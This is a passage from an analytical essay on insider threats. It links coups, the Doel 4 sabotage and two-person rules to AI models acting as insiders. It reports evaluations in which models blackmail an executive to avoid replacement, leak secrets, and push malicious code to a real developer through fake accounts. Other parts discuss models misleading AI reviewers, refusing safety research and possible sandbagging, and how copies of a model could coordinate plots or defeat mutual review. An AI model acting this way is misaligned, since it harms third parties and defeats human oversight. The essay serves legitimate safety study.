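Singh reports that 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000, as did two thirds of those in Latin America and half of those in Asia. Powell and Thyne found that only 2.6 per cent of all coup attempts took place in Europe. European armies have plenty of weapons, so a lack of weapons can't explain the low figure.

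Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that professional officers see themselves as experts who serve the state and leave politics to civilians. Samuel Finer replied in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that professional pride can also draw officers into politics, because they may decide that they serve the nation and not the government of the day. Chile's plotters came from an army known for staying out of politics. Finer put more weight on legitimacy, the extent to which the public accepts the existing institutions' right to rule.

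Public opinion alone is a weak defence. The author of the *Good Authority* review had once predicted that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because its citizens overwhelmingly rejected military rule, and she later wrote that she had been "totally wrong" to reason this way. In Singh's theory the opinions that matter are those of officers about one another. An officer in a country with no history of coups expects his colleagues to refuse, and he can't easily find out whether he is mistaken, because even asking them could end his career. A recent coup changes these expectations. In a statistical model described in LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a coup in the past five years raised a country's predicted risk by about ten percentage points. (The strongest predictor was how much influence the military already had in government.)

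An army can stay out of politics for decades even if few of its officers are committed to democracy. Juan Carlos wrote in his memoirs that about half of the captains general favoured the coup but would not act against him. The 2026 files can't confirm this, and he had reason to make his part look decisive. If he was right, obedience to the king saved the constitution that night, and the same generals might have joined a coup that he supported.

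### Copies of one model as plotters

Human plotters have to recruit, and anyone they approach may report them, as happened to Tejero in 1978. If each of ten recruits independently has a one-in-ten chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none of them does is about 35 per cent (0.9 to the tenth power). Copies of one AI model might not need to recruit one another. If ten copies had the same one-in-ten chance but always responded alike, the chance that none would report the plot would be 90 per cent, because either all would report it or none would. They would also have much the same goals, so they might avoid a quarrel like the one between Armada and Tejero.

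The similarity can also help developers. If one copy reports a plot or is caught misbehaving, developers learn something about all the others and can retrain or withdraw them together. A copy that acts too early therefore puts every other copy at risk. In practice, copies do not always respond alike, because their tasks, instructions and information differ, and most models' answers vary somewhat even when the input is the same.

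Copies would also have to act at the same time, which may be harder for them than for officers. Milans del Bosch could meet other generals in private, but two copies of a model may have no channel that their developers can't read. They also may not know how many other copies are running or what those copies are doing. Portuguese officers coordinated their 1974 coup with songs on the radio, but they had agreed beforehand on what the songs meant. Copies that reason alike might settle on the same signal without discussing it, but each would have to be confident that the others had done so, and that the apparent signal was neither a coincidence nor a test.

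Shared training may make copies of an AI willing to act together without giving them any way to know when to act. Developers would weaken that protection against coordinated action if they gave the copies shared memory or let them exchange messages that nobody reviewed.

### Coups by people who use AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a different danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They argue that anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed other people's cooperation, and that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need. A very small group, or even one person, might then carry out a coup, including in an established democracy.

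They see three ways this could happen. A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that later pass security tests and are deployed in the armed forces. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development until they were strong enough to take over.

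The Spanish case supports their starting point. Juste telephoned the palace, and the colonel at the air base refused to cooperate. A commander with obedient AI systems in place of these two men would not have met this resistance. As the only player in the game, he would not have needed to make success look certain to anyone.

The argument is weaker when applied to the transition. Until AI systems have replaced nearly everyone whose refusal matters, a plotter still has to worry about those who remain. He also needs engineers to build and install the systems, and they could report him much as Tejero's colleagues did. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that AI could increasingly do this work too. They recommend rules against such uses, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical government systems from several independent suppliers, which resembles counterbalancing.

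In a coup of this kind, the defector is a person, and the AI system may be doing exactly what its commander tells it. A secret loyalty falls between this and defection by the AI system itself, because the system deceives the institution that deploys it but serves another human. Audits for hidden goals could help against both secret loyalties and misalignment, but they would not flag a system that openly obeys a disloyal general.

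An AI system that always obeys its commander is less likely to defect on its own, but it would also obey a commander who was staging a coup. A system trained to refuse unlawful orders could do what Juste and the air base colonel did, but it would have to judge which orders were lawful, and it could be mistaken or manipulated. Juste could check the plotters' story by telephoning someone he trusted. An AI system would need a similarly reliable way to check whether an order came from the authority named in it.

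## The Doel 4 reactor, 2014: sabotage by an insider never identified

The Spanish coup failed because its leaders needed the help of officers who refused it. Nuclear plants try to create the same obstacle in everyday work, so that nobody can do serious damage alone. The Doel 4 reactor near Antwerp in Belgium had no rule requiring a second person in August 2014, when someone with legitimate access wrecked its turbine. Investigators never identified the person responsible.

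### The shutdown and the investigation

On 5 August 2014 someone deliberately drained the oil that lubricated the reactor's steam turbine. The turbine overheated and seized, and the reactor shut down automatically. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2016), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, says there was never any danger of a radioactive release, because the turbine stood in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The plant's operator, Electrabel, says in its statement *Doel 4* that the reactor restarted on 19 December and that 600 people worked on the repairs.

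The repair cost about €30 million, according to Business Recorder. The reactor produced no electricity for four and a half months, and the Belgian broadcaster BRF puts the combined cost of the repair and the outage at just under €140 million.

Federal prosecutors took over the case because of a possible terrorist motive. An official quoted in VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* thought the culprit had prepared for a long time. Investigators also considered an employee with a grudge against management, but they never established a motive, and nobody claimed responsibility. In November 2019 the police published a composite portrait, and dozens of people called with tips. Galindo's *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* reports that prosecutors said the culprit had to be an employee or subcontractor, and that the police thought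 others might have helped. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that the investigation ended in 2021 without charges, although prosecutors still had to decide whether suspicions about certain people justified a trial. BRF reports that the file closed in 2022.

Weak security at the plant was part of the reason investigators never identified the saboteur. Some important places had no cameras, and the badge system let employees into areas where their jobs did not require them to be. This left investigators with too many possible suspects, as the FBI had when it lost Motorin and Martynov.

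There may have been warnings. Alex Polfliet, an energy expert who published a book about the case in 2024, pointed to two attempts to sabotage pumps in the preceding weeks. Investigators also found locks filled with glue. Nobody has shown that the same person did all this. Polfliet thinks the plant had a security problem. He notes that two employees left for Syria in 2012, and that the plant reportedly dismissed about 60 people on security grounds after the sabotage. BRF points out that this doesn't prove anything about who drained the oil.

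One of the men who went to Syria had inspected welds at the plant and had passed a security check for its most sensitive areas. His family said he became radicalised after the check. The Belfer Center notes that he is not a suspect, because he had left two years earlier. His history is known, but nobody can say when the saboteur became disloyal or why he or she acted on 5 August. Polfliet also asked whether the people once under suspicion still work in the same part of the plant. The answer still matters because ENGIE, Electrabel's parent company, has restarted Doel 4 after an overhaul and will run it for another ten years (ENGIE, 2025).

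### Why institutions miss insiders

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws ten lessons for nuclear managers from failures in intelligence agencies, armies, banks and other organisations. In every theft of nuclear material where investigators know how it was done, insiders either stole the material or helped. Yet managers tend to assume that insider crime happens only elsewhere. Casinos and diamond mines, by contrast, expect some employees to steal. An organisation that sees its staff as a carefully chosen elite has reasons to praise their loyalty, and its leaders may come to believe the praise.

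Bunn and Sagan's main example is the murder of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. In June 1984 her government sent troops against Sikh separatists occupying the Golden Temple in Amritsar. She received death threats, and her staff posted extra guards at her residence. The officer in charge of her security later said they had prepared for an attack from outside. Other officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her house. On 31 October two of her Sikh guards, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, killed her. Beant was a long-serving bodyguard and her favourite, while Satwant had joined recently. Like Tchiani's men in Niger, they already had the access an outside attacker would have had to fight for.

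Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for political reasons, but this is easier to see in hindsight. Gandhi had a serious reason to object to the proposal, since it would have moved every Sikh guard, most of whom were presumably loyal. The timing seems more instructive, because Beant Singh had earned his place before June 1984, when a single event gave him and Satwant Singh the same motive.

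Managers also trust background checks too much. Ames passed two polygraph tests, and many insiders turn to crime only after years in the job. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, was a trusted employee who had worked there for many years.

Organizations can fail to act on even very clear warnings. Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. All his official evaluations were positive. Two counterterrorism offices each thought the other was monitoring his emails to a suspected terrorist. Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 per cent of whom had already worried their supervisors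 or colleagues. The study covered only saboteurs, so it doesn't show how well such warnings predict sabotage.

Security planners often discount conspiracies too. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the insider crimes in one database. In 1998, a group at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

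### Continuing review and the two-person rule

A *reliability programme* continues to assess employees after their first background check. *Aftercare Guidelines* (De Laet, 2024), written for Belgium's nuclear regulator, describes screening as "only a snapshot" and recommends following people throughout their careers. Colleagues and managers report changes such as money problems, drug abuse or growing conflict at work. The employer considers the reports together and can then offer help, change the person's post or ask the authorities to investigate. Monitoring is closest for posts where someone could do the most damage.

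De Laet acknowledges that no complete list of warning signs exists and that a change in behaviour often has an innocent cause. The guidelines therefore favour support over punishment where possible, since staff who expect sanctions will keep quiet about themselves and each other. There is some evidence for treating discontent as a security matter, as 92 per cent of the cases in the study of computer sabotage followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion or dismissal. Belgian plants can choose which of De Laet's measures to adopt, and privacy law limits how far they can go. In 2016 an outside expert told Regan that Belgium still screened nuclear staff less comprehensively than other countries did (*Brussels attacks renew concerns over global nuclear security*).

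*Separated duties* divide a task so that no single employee can complete it, as when one person requests a payment and another must approve it. The *two-person rule* forbids anyone from performing a sensitive act or entering a sensitive area alone. After the sabotage at Doel, the regulator introduced the two-person rule for certain areas of every Belgian nuclear power station, along with more cameras and changes to the badge system (The Brussels Times, *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*). Electrabel also put extra locks on major installations and closed some areas to staff.

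The great advantage of the two-person rule is that it can work even when nobody has recognised the disloyal employee. But the second person can fail without being disloyal. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to cooperate to open the vault. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both men to help. (Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.)

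### Why it is hard to tell whether these measures work

American nuclear plants have had few serious insider cases. Sagan gives their reliability programmes much of the credit, but warns that success can lead to complacency. He may be right about the programmes, but there would also be few cases if hardly any nuclear workers wanted to do harm. The count also depends on what people consider serious. An American regulatory study found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders.

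Prevented sabotage leaves little trace. An employee who decides against it because a colleague is always present leaves nothing to record. If an employer removes someone early, nobody learns whether that person would have acted. The 60 reported dismissals at Doel might have prevented several disasters or none.

A clean record is also weak evidence. Suppose that a reactor without a two-person rule suffers serious sabotage once in 200 years on average, a rate invented for illustration. Seven such reactors, the number Belgium had in 2014, would have a 70 per cent chance of going ten years without any. If the rule halved the rate, that chance would rise only to 84 per cent. Yet in their Belfer Center report, Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) describe security managers who cite decades without a theft or attack as proof that their measures are good enough.

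Tests could provide better evidence, but realistic ones are hard to run. Bunn and Sagan explain that a fully realistic test could endanger safety or the testers, while a test that staff know about doesn't show how they normally behave. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the guard company earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for its exercises. In 2004 an inspector found that its managers had told the guards beforehand which buildings the mock attackers would target. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and reached the building that held the plant's highly enriched uranium. According to the Belfer Center, officials at headquarters would have named Y-12's security programme as one of their strongest before the break-in.

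### The arithmetic of a second person

Suppose that each of two employees is disloyal with probability q. If their loyalties are independent, both are disloyal with probability q². If they are not, the probability is

q² + r × q(1 − q),

where r is the correlation between them. At r = 0, one employee's disloyalty reveals nothing about the other's. At r = 1, either both are loyal or both are disloyal. The formula follows from the definition of correlation: r is the amount by which the chance of joint disloyalty exceeds q², divided by q(1 − q), the variance of each employee's disloyalty. If one employee in a thousand is disloyal, the results are:

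| Correlation | Chance that both are disloyal | Chance that the second is disloyal if the first is |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| r = 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| r = 1 | 1 in 1,000 | certain |

A second person therefore reduces the risk a thousandfold if the two are independent, but only about tenfold if there is even a small correlation between them (r = 0.1).

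The two employees don't need to know each other for this to happen. Suppose that everyone is loyal except in one year out of a hundred, when a crisis makes one employee in ten disloyal. Averaged over all years, one employee in a thousand is disloyal, as before. But the chance that both members of a pair are disloyal is one in 100 in the crisis year, or one in 10,000 averaged over the century. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. The attack on the Golden Temple may have been such a crisis for Gandhi's Sikh guards. Requiring a third person would reduce the risk by only another factor of ten.

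The formula assumes the employer picks the pair at random. A disloyal employee who can choose his partner is more likely to end up with another disloyal one. If he has 100 colleagues, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is nearly 10 per cent. He would still have to find that colleague without alerting the others, and employers can make this harder by assigning the pairs and changing them often. Two disloyal people who don't know about each other may also both follow the rules, since each thinks the other would report him.

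### When the second person is a copy

AI developers can apply the two-person rule by having one AI system approve another's actions. If both are copies of one model, r is probably close to 1. Every copy runs on the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so if training has given the model a tendency to work against its principal, every copy will have it. Among a thousand employees, a q of 0.001 means that about one is disloyal. With a thousand copies of a model, it means a 99.9 per cent chance that none is disloyal and a 0.1 per cent chance that all are, and adding more copies as reviewers does not change those odds.

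A second copy with different instructions and information can still catch a careless mistake, or notice that someone has manipulated the first copy with a misleading document. But if both copies share a bad goal, the second has little reason to object.

Developers could lower r by using a reviewer built by another company. The correlation would probably not fall to zero, because companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, but even a correlation of 0.1 would make joint disloyalty about a tenth as likely as with copies. Developers would find it hard to confirm a correlation that low, because they would need to observe enough disloyalty to count how often two models shared it. A human reviewer is less likely to share a model's goals, but might approve work that is too long or complicated to follow.

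## AI models in the insider's position: tests from 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, researchers have given AI models an employee's access to email, code or computer networks, and sometimes a reason to misuse it. Unlike the police at Doel, who had a single act of sabotage to study, they can put the same model in the same position hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which helps to show what its behaviour depends on.

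### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic itself. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main scenario, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then learned from the email that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, was taking the company in a different direction and would replace Alex later that day with a model that shared his aims. Other emails revealed that Johnson was having an affair.

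Nobody told the models to blackmail Johnson, but the researchers had ruled out the obvious alternatives. In the emails, colleagues had already failed to change his mind, the rest of the board was out of reach, and his likely successors agreed with him. In a second scenario, which tested leaking, someone claiming to represent a rival firm that shared Alex's goal asked for confidential military blueprints. The emails made clear that nobody planned to replace Alex.

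The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. These are the results for six of the 16:

| Model | Blackmail: conflict of goals and threat of replacement | Blackmail: threat of replacement only | Leaking: conflict of goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
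| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came in one of Llama 4 Maverick's 100 runs.

The models don't seem to have shared a single motive. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Johnson when the only threat was replacement, so self-preservation was apparently not enough to motivate it. Claude Opus 4 usually did, even though it had read in the emails that its successor would have the same goals. Its reasons are unclear, but Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, muddled reasoning about what the company needed, and distrust of the set-up.

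The assigned goal also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 84 per cent of runs when instructed to value individual autonomy, but in only 2 per cent when instructed to put ethical principles first. Because the model had only just received these goals in its instructions, the results are better evidence of how far a model will go for an assigned goal than of any goal it keeps from one job to the next.

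Direct prohibitions helped only partly. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information. When both the threat and the conflict were present, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent and its leaking rate from 96 to 75 per cent.

### Were the models acting a part?

Anthropic raised several objections to its own study. The scenarios forced a choice between failure and harm, whereas a real office usually has other options. They also placed the affair and the planned replacement close together, which may have suggested to the models that they were meant to use the affair to stop the replacement. In an even more contrived version, Johnson was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and Alex could cancel the call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled it in more than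 half of their runs.

The researchers had also repeatedly rewritten the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave more. The 96 per cent figure came from a search for conditions in which a model acts against its employer, so it is not a base rate, just as a list of famous coups does not show how often generals are disloyal. It shows that the model could act this way, but Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

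A more basic objection is that the models may have treated the scenario as a story and written what an AI system in a film would do. To test this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Over 500 runs, it answered "evaluation" in 64.8 per cent and "real" in 21.4 per cent, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Johnson in 6.5 per cent of the runs it called an evaluation and 55.1 per cent of those it called real. One would expect the opposite if the model had only been playing along with an obvious fiction.

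This is suggestive, but the researchers didn't choose which runs the model would call real. Whatever led the model to call a run real may also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged that a model's written reasoning may differ from the process that produces its actions.

The figures also imply that asking the model to consider whether it was in a test prevented most of the blackmail. The model blackmailed Johnson in about 80 of the 431 runs in which it gave a verdict. Even if it had done so in all 69 of the others, the overall rate would have been only 30 per cent, compared with at least 86 per cent when nobody raised the question.

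Later evidence suggests that fiction was part of the cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations. The researchers think that when these models had to act as agents, they fell back on what they had learned earlier from their training text, including science fiction about treacherous machines. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. The researchers then trained a model on invented stories about AI systems that behave well, and misbehaviour fell even though the stories did not focus on blackmail. A larger collection, which added documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

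Blackmail by a model would do an employer much the same harm whether or not the model was playing a role, but the explanation matters for judging what causes the behaviour. Ana Montes was loyal to Cuba before she joined her agency and remained so while she worked there. A tendency that weakens when the model is given a different name, or after it is exposed to stories of better behaviour, is much less like that kind of loyalty.

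### Training the blackmail away

The blackmail rates from 2025 no longer apply, at least to Anthropic's models. The Jerusalem Post reports the company's finding that its models have not blackmailed anyone in testing since Claude Haiku 4.5. How much this proves depends on how Anthropic achieved it.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious method of generating scenarios much like the tests and training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also explained why the AI was refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

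The researchers got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text by using a very different set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its principles better, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

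Training on scenarios like the test carries a risk that the Chilean case also illustrates, which is that rewarding signs of loyalty can produce more of those signs without more loyalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They add that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models Anthropic has trained this way.

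The good results of later Claude models are therefore better evidence than those of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. They are still not proof, partly because the 2025 study is public and newer models' training data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training ended before the study was published, so that these models could not recognise the scenario.

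Anthropic's follow-up to the 2025 study describes four other kinds of failure in simulated workplaces. Agents altered records, for example, or hid a change they had made to code.

### The attack of July 2026

The researchers in the 2025 study scripted both the temptation and the victim. A year later, a model attacked a real person whom the testers had not made part of the exercise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could hack, using exercises in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to see what they can do. The models could therefore reach the outside world without breaking out of the test environment.

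XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 actions on the real internet that it had not permitted. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

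In the worst of these, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It concluded that the target network must be getting software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and looked for a project there that it could use to get in. It chose one that belonged to a real developer with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 opened an account under a false identity, submitted a change containing malicious code, and emailed the developer urging them to accept it. When another programmer reviewed the code and warned that it was dangerous, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to vouch for it. It called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried to put the malicious code back. It stopped only when the run reached its length limit.

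The developer never accepted the change, and AISI (2026) found that the attack caused no real harm. In six of the other eight runs, according to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at a password for the computer running the test. In five, it tried to mislead AI systems it expected to review its code.

AISI's own mistakes made matters worse. Some versions of the exercise prohibited the network that a model needed for the intended solution, and in seven of ten such runs Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route. An honest agent could have reported that the task was impossible, as an employer would want a person with contradictory orders to do.

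These methods resemble a spy's, but Mythos 5 lied to strangers to finish the task AISI had set, and the published accounts give no evidence of another goal. It was closer to a salesman who bribes an official to meet his target than to Aldrich Ames. It still broke its principal's limits, and it kept going after someone had caught it.

Anthropic had already found four other incidents in which its models reached the real internet during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them by mistake. The company then searched its records for similar behaviour. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan and found nothing else as serious. Hardly any of the human cases come with a count of how many records were checked. However, using Claude to check Claude models raises the problem of using a copy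 as the second person in a two-person check.

### Replaying the attack

Unlike the Belgian police, AISI could rerun its incident. A model on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was real and had no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary, while another AI system simulated the internet so that the replay could harm nobody.

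They also questioned the model separately. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section saying DO NOT ATTACK, it continued in three of 25 runs.

The evidence of harm changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. A direct order stopped most of the attacks, which is somewhat reassuring for employers, but only about misconduct they have thought to forbid. The order named the exact act that Mythos 5 was about to commit, and in three runs Mythos 5 committed it anyway.

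During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the developer as a simulated character. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for this belief. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such a file. In 12 per cent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year was 2026. It sometimes argued, circularly, that the person could not be real because the organisers would never allow an attack on a real person.

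All the bad arguments supported continuing. Mythos 5 also made more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the motive was to complete the task. They hypothesise that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish, though they describe the evidence as indirect.

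If they are right, a model can behave this way without a hidden goal. Mythos 5 wrote out its plans, including how to disguise the malicious code, in reasoning that AISI could read. A schemer trying to fool AISI would presumably have been more discreet. But motivated reasoning also makes supervision harder. In one of the earlier incidents, an automated monitor at Anthropic would probably not have flagged the model's conduct, because the model's own account made it look acceptable.

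The researchers also gave the same half-finished attack to other models. All but one of the six models in their main comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, often continued it even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The size of this mismatch between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch was clear in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and slight or absent in the rest.

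These replays probably exaggerate how willing the other models were to attack, because each inherited a plan that Mythos 5 had already begun. XenoSpectrum reports that attacks almost never stopped once they had started. Ames said he had felt unable to step back over the line he had crossed, but a model may continue simply because the summary presents the attack as its current work.

### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

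Järviniemi and colleagues tested which models would start an attack themselves. They wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly permitted target, and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why some runs stopped short of this.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
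|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

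The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would have been wrong or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly found the attack too difficult. A more capable model with the same dispositions as GPT-5.5 might succeed where GPT-5.5 gave up. OpenAI's models behaved worse as they became more capable, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the same trend.

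Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, the company suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models had noticed the test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of conduct, not skill) in 2 per cent of runs. The newer Claude models raised it much more often, and in the replays this usually led them not to attack.

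Some arithmetic shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose that a newer model is really no better than Mythos 5. It attacks in 60 per cent of the runs in which it suspects nothing, and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of its runs, researchers will measure an attack rate of

0.6 × (1 − s).

If the model suspected a test in 80 per cent of runs, the measured rate would still be 12 per cent. To reach Mythos 5.1's 0.3 per cent, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5 per cent of runs, so awareness could explain the whole improvement only if it was almost universal. If training had already reduced the rate to 10 per cent in runs where the model suspected nothing, suspicion in 97 per cent of runs would be enough to explain the rest.

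A model may notice that it is being tested without writing this down, so counting the runs in which it mentions a test can understate how often it notices. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time, though it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2 per cent of runs. The question may have suggested the answer, so the true share of runs in which it noticed probably lies between the two figures.

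Opus 5.5's clean record in 300 runs also does not rule out a low rate of attacks. A model that attacked in one run out of 200, on average, would still have about a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without attacking.

A model's belief that nothing in its environment is real can have the opposite effect to awareness of a test. The model may do things to victims it thinks are imaginary that it would not do to real people, so its results could overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It was right, which makes its figure of 32 per cent hard to interpret, though its attacks still broke its instructions. But in July Mythos 5 wrongly believed that its victim was imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that one of its models suspected a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its real internal work. They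 recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model says that it is in a simulation.

For this reason, good conduct is harder to interpret than bad conduct. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may have learned to be careful whenever circumstances seem suspicious, and may be just as careful in real work. Or it may behave well only because someone is checking, which is the King Lear problem in a form that researchers can partly measure. The results in the table fit both explanations. They also fit a lasting hidden goal, which these tests could not distinguish from an ordinary habit of caution.

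### Poor work on safety research

Tests that look for attacks will miss an agent that merely does its job badly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed case of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research.

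When a model refuses a task, the laboratory loses some work, but its staff know about the refusal and can argue with the model, retrain it or give the job to someone else. A model that kept its objections to itself could deliberately do the work badly, like a soldier who disapproves of the war and shoots to miss. That would be closer to scheming than most of what Mythos 5 did, because the model would be misleading its own principal and not just outsiders. But it need not have a lasting hidden goal, since a moral objection to one kind of task would be enough to explain its behaviour.

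A supervisor who looked only at results would be slow to detect such a model. As an invented example, the model might complete 50 per cent of the items in ordinary research but only 40 per cent in equally hard safety research. If the items are independent, the supervisor would need almost 400 of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant gap at the usual threshold. A supervisor who saw only the safety research would have no reason to think 40 per cent was low.

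## What the cases share, and where AI systems differ from human insiders

Asking the same five questions of all eight human cases gives these answers:

| Case | Source of trust | When disloyalty formed | What set the moment | Visible signs | What exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames and Hanssen | Jobs in counterintelligence | Ames after more than 20 years' service, Hanssen within about three | Debt for Ames; money and self-regard for Hanssen | Unexplained cash, security breaches | Bank records; a paid Russian source |
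| Garbo | Years of reports, some of them true | Before the Germans recruited him | D-Day | Mistakes about Britain | Nothing |
| Richard of Gloucester | Service to his brother | Disputed: April to June 1483 | The king's approaching coronation | Arrests of the king's relatives | Nothing in time |
| The Mamluks | Training and service in the sultan's household | Probably after the heir arrived | The heir's plan to replace them | An earlier desertion and a mutiny | Nothing |
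| Pinochet | Deference, and Prats's recommendation | Disputed: just before or just after his promotion | Other officers were ready to act | Many of a coup, few about him | Nothing |
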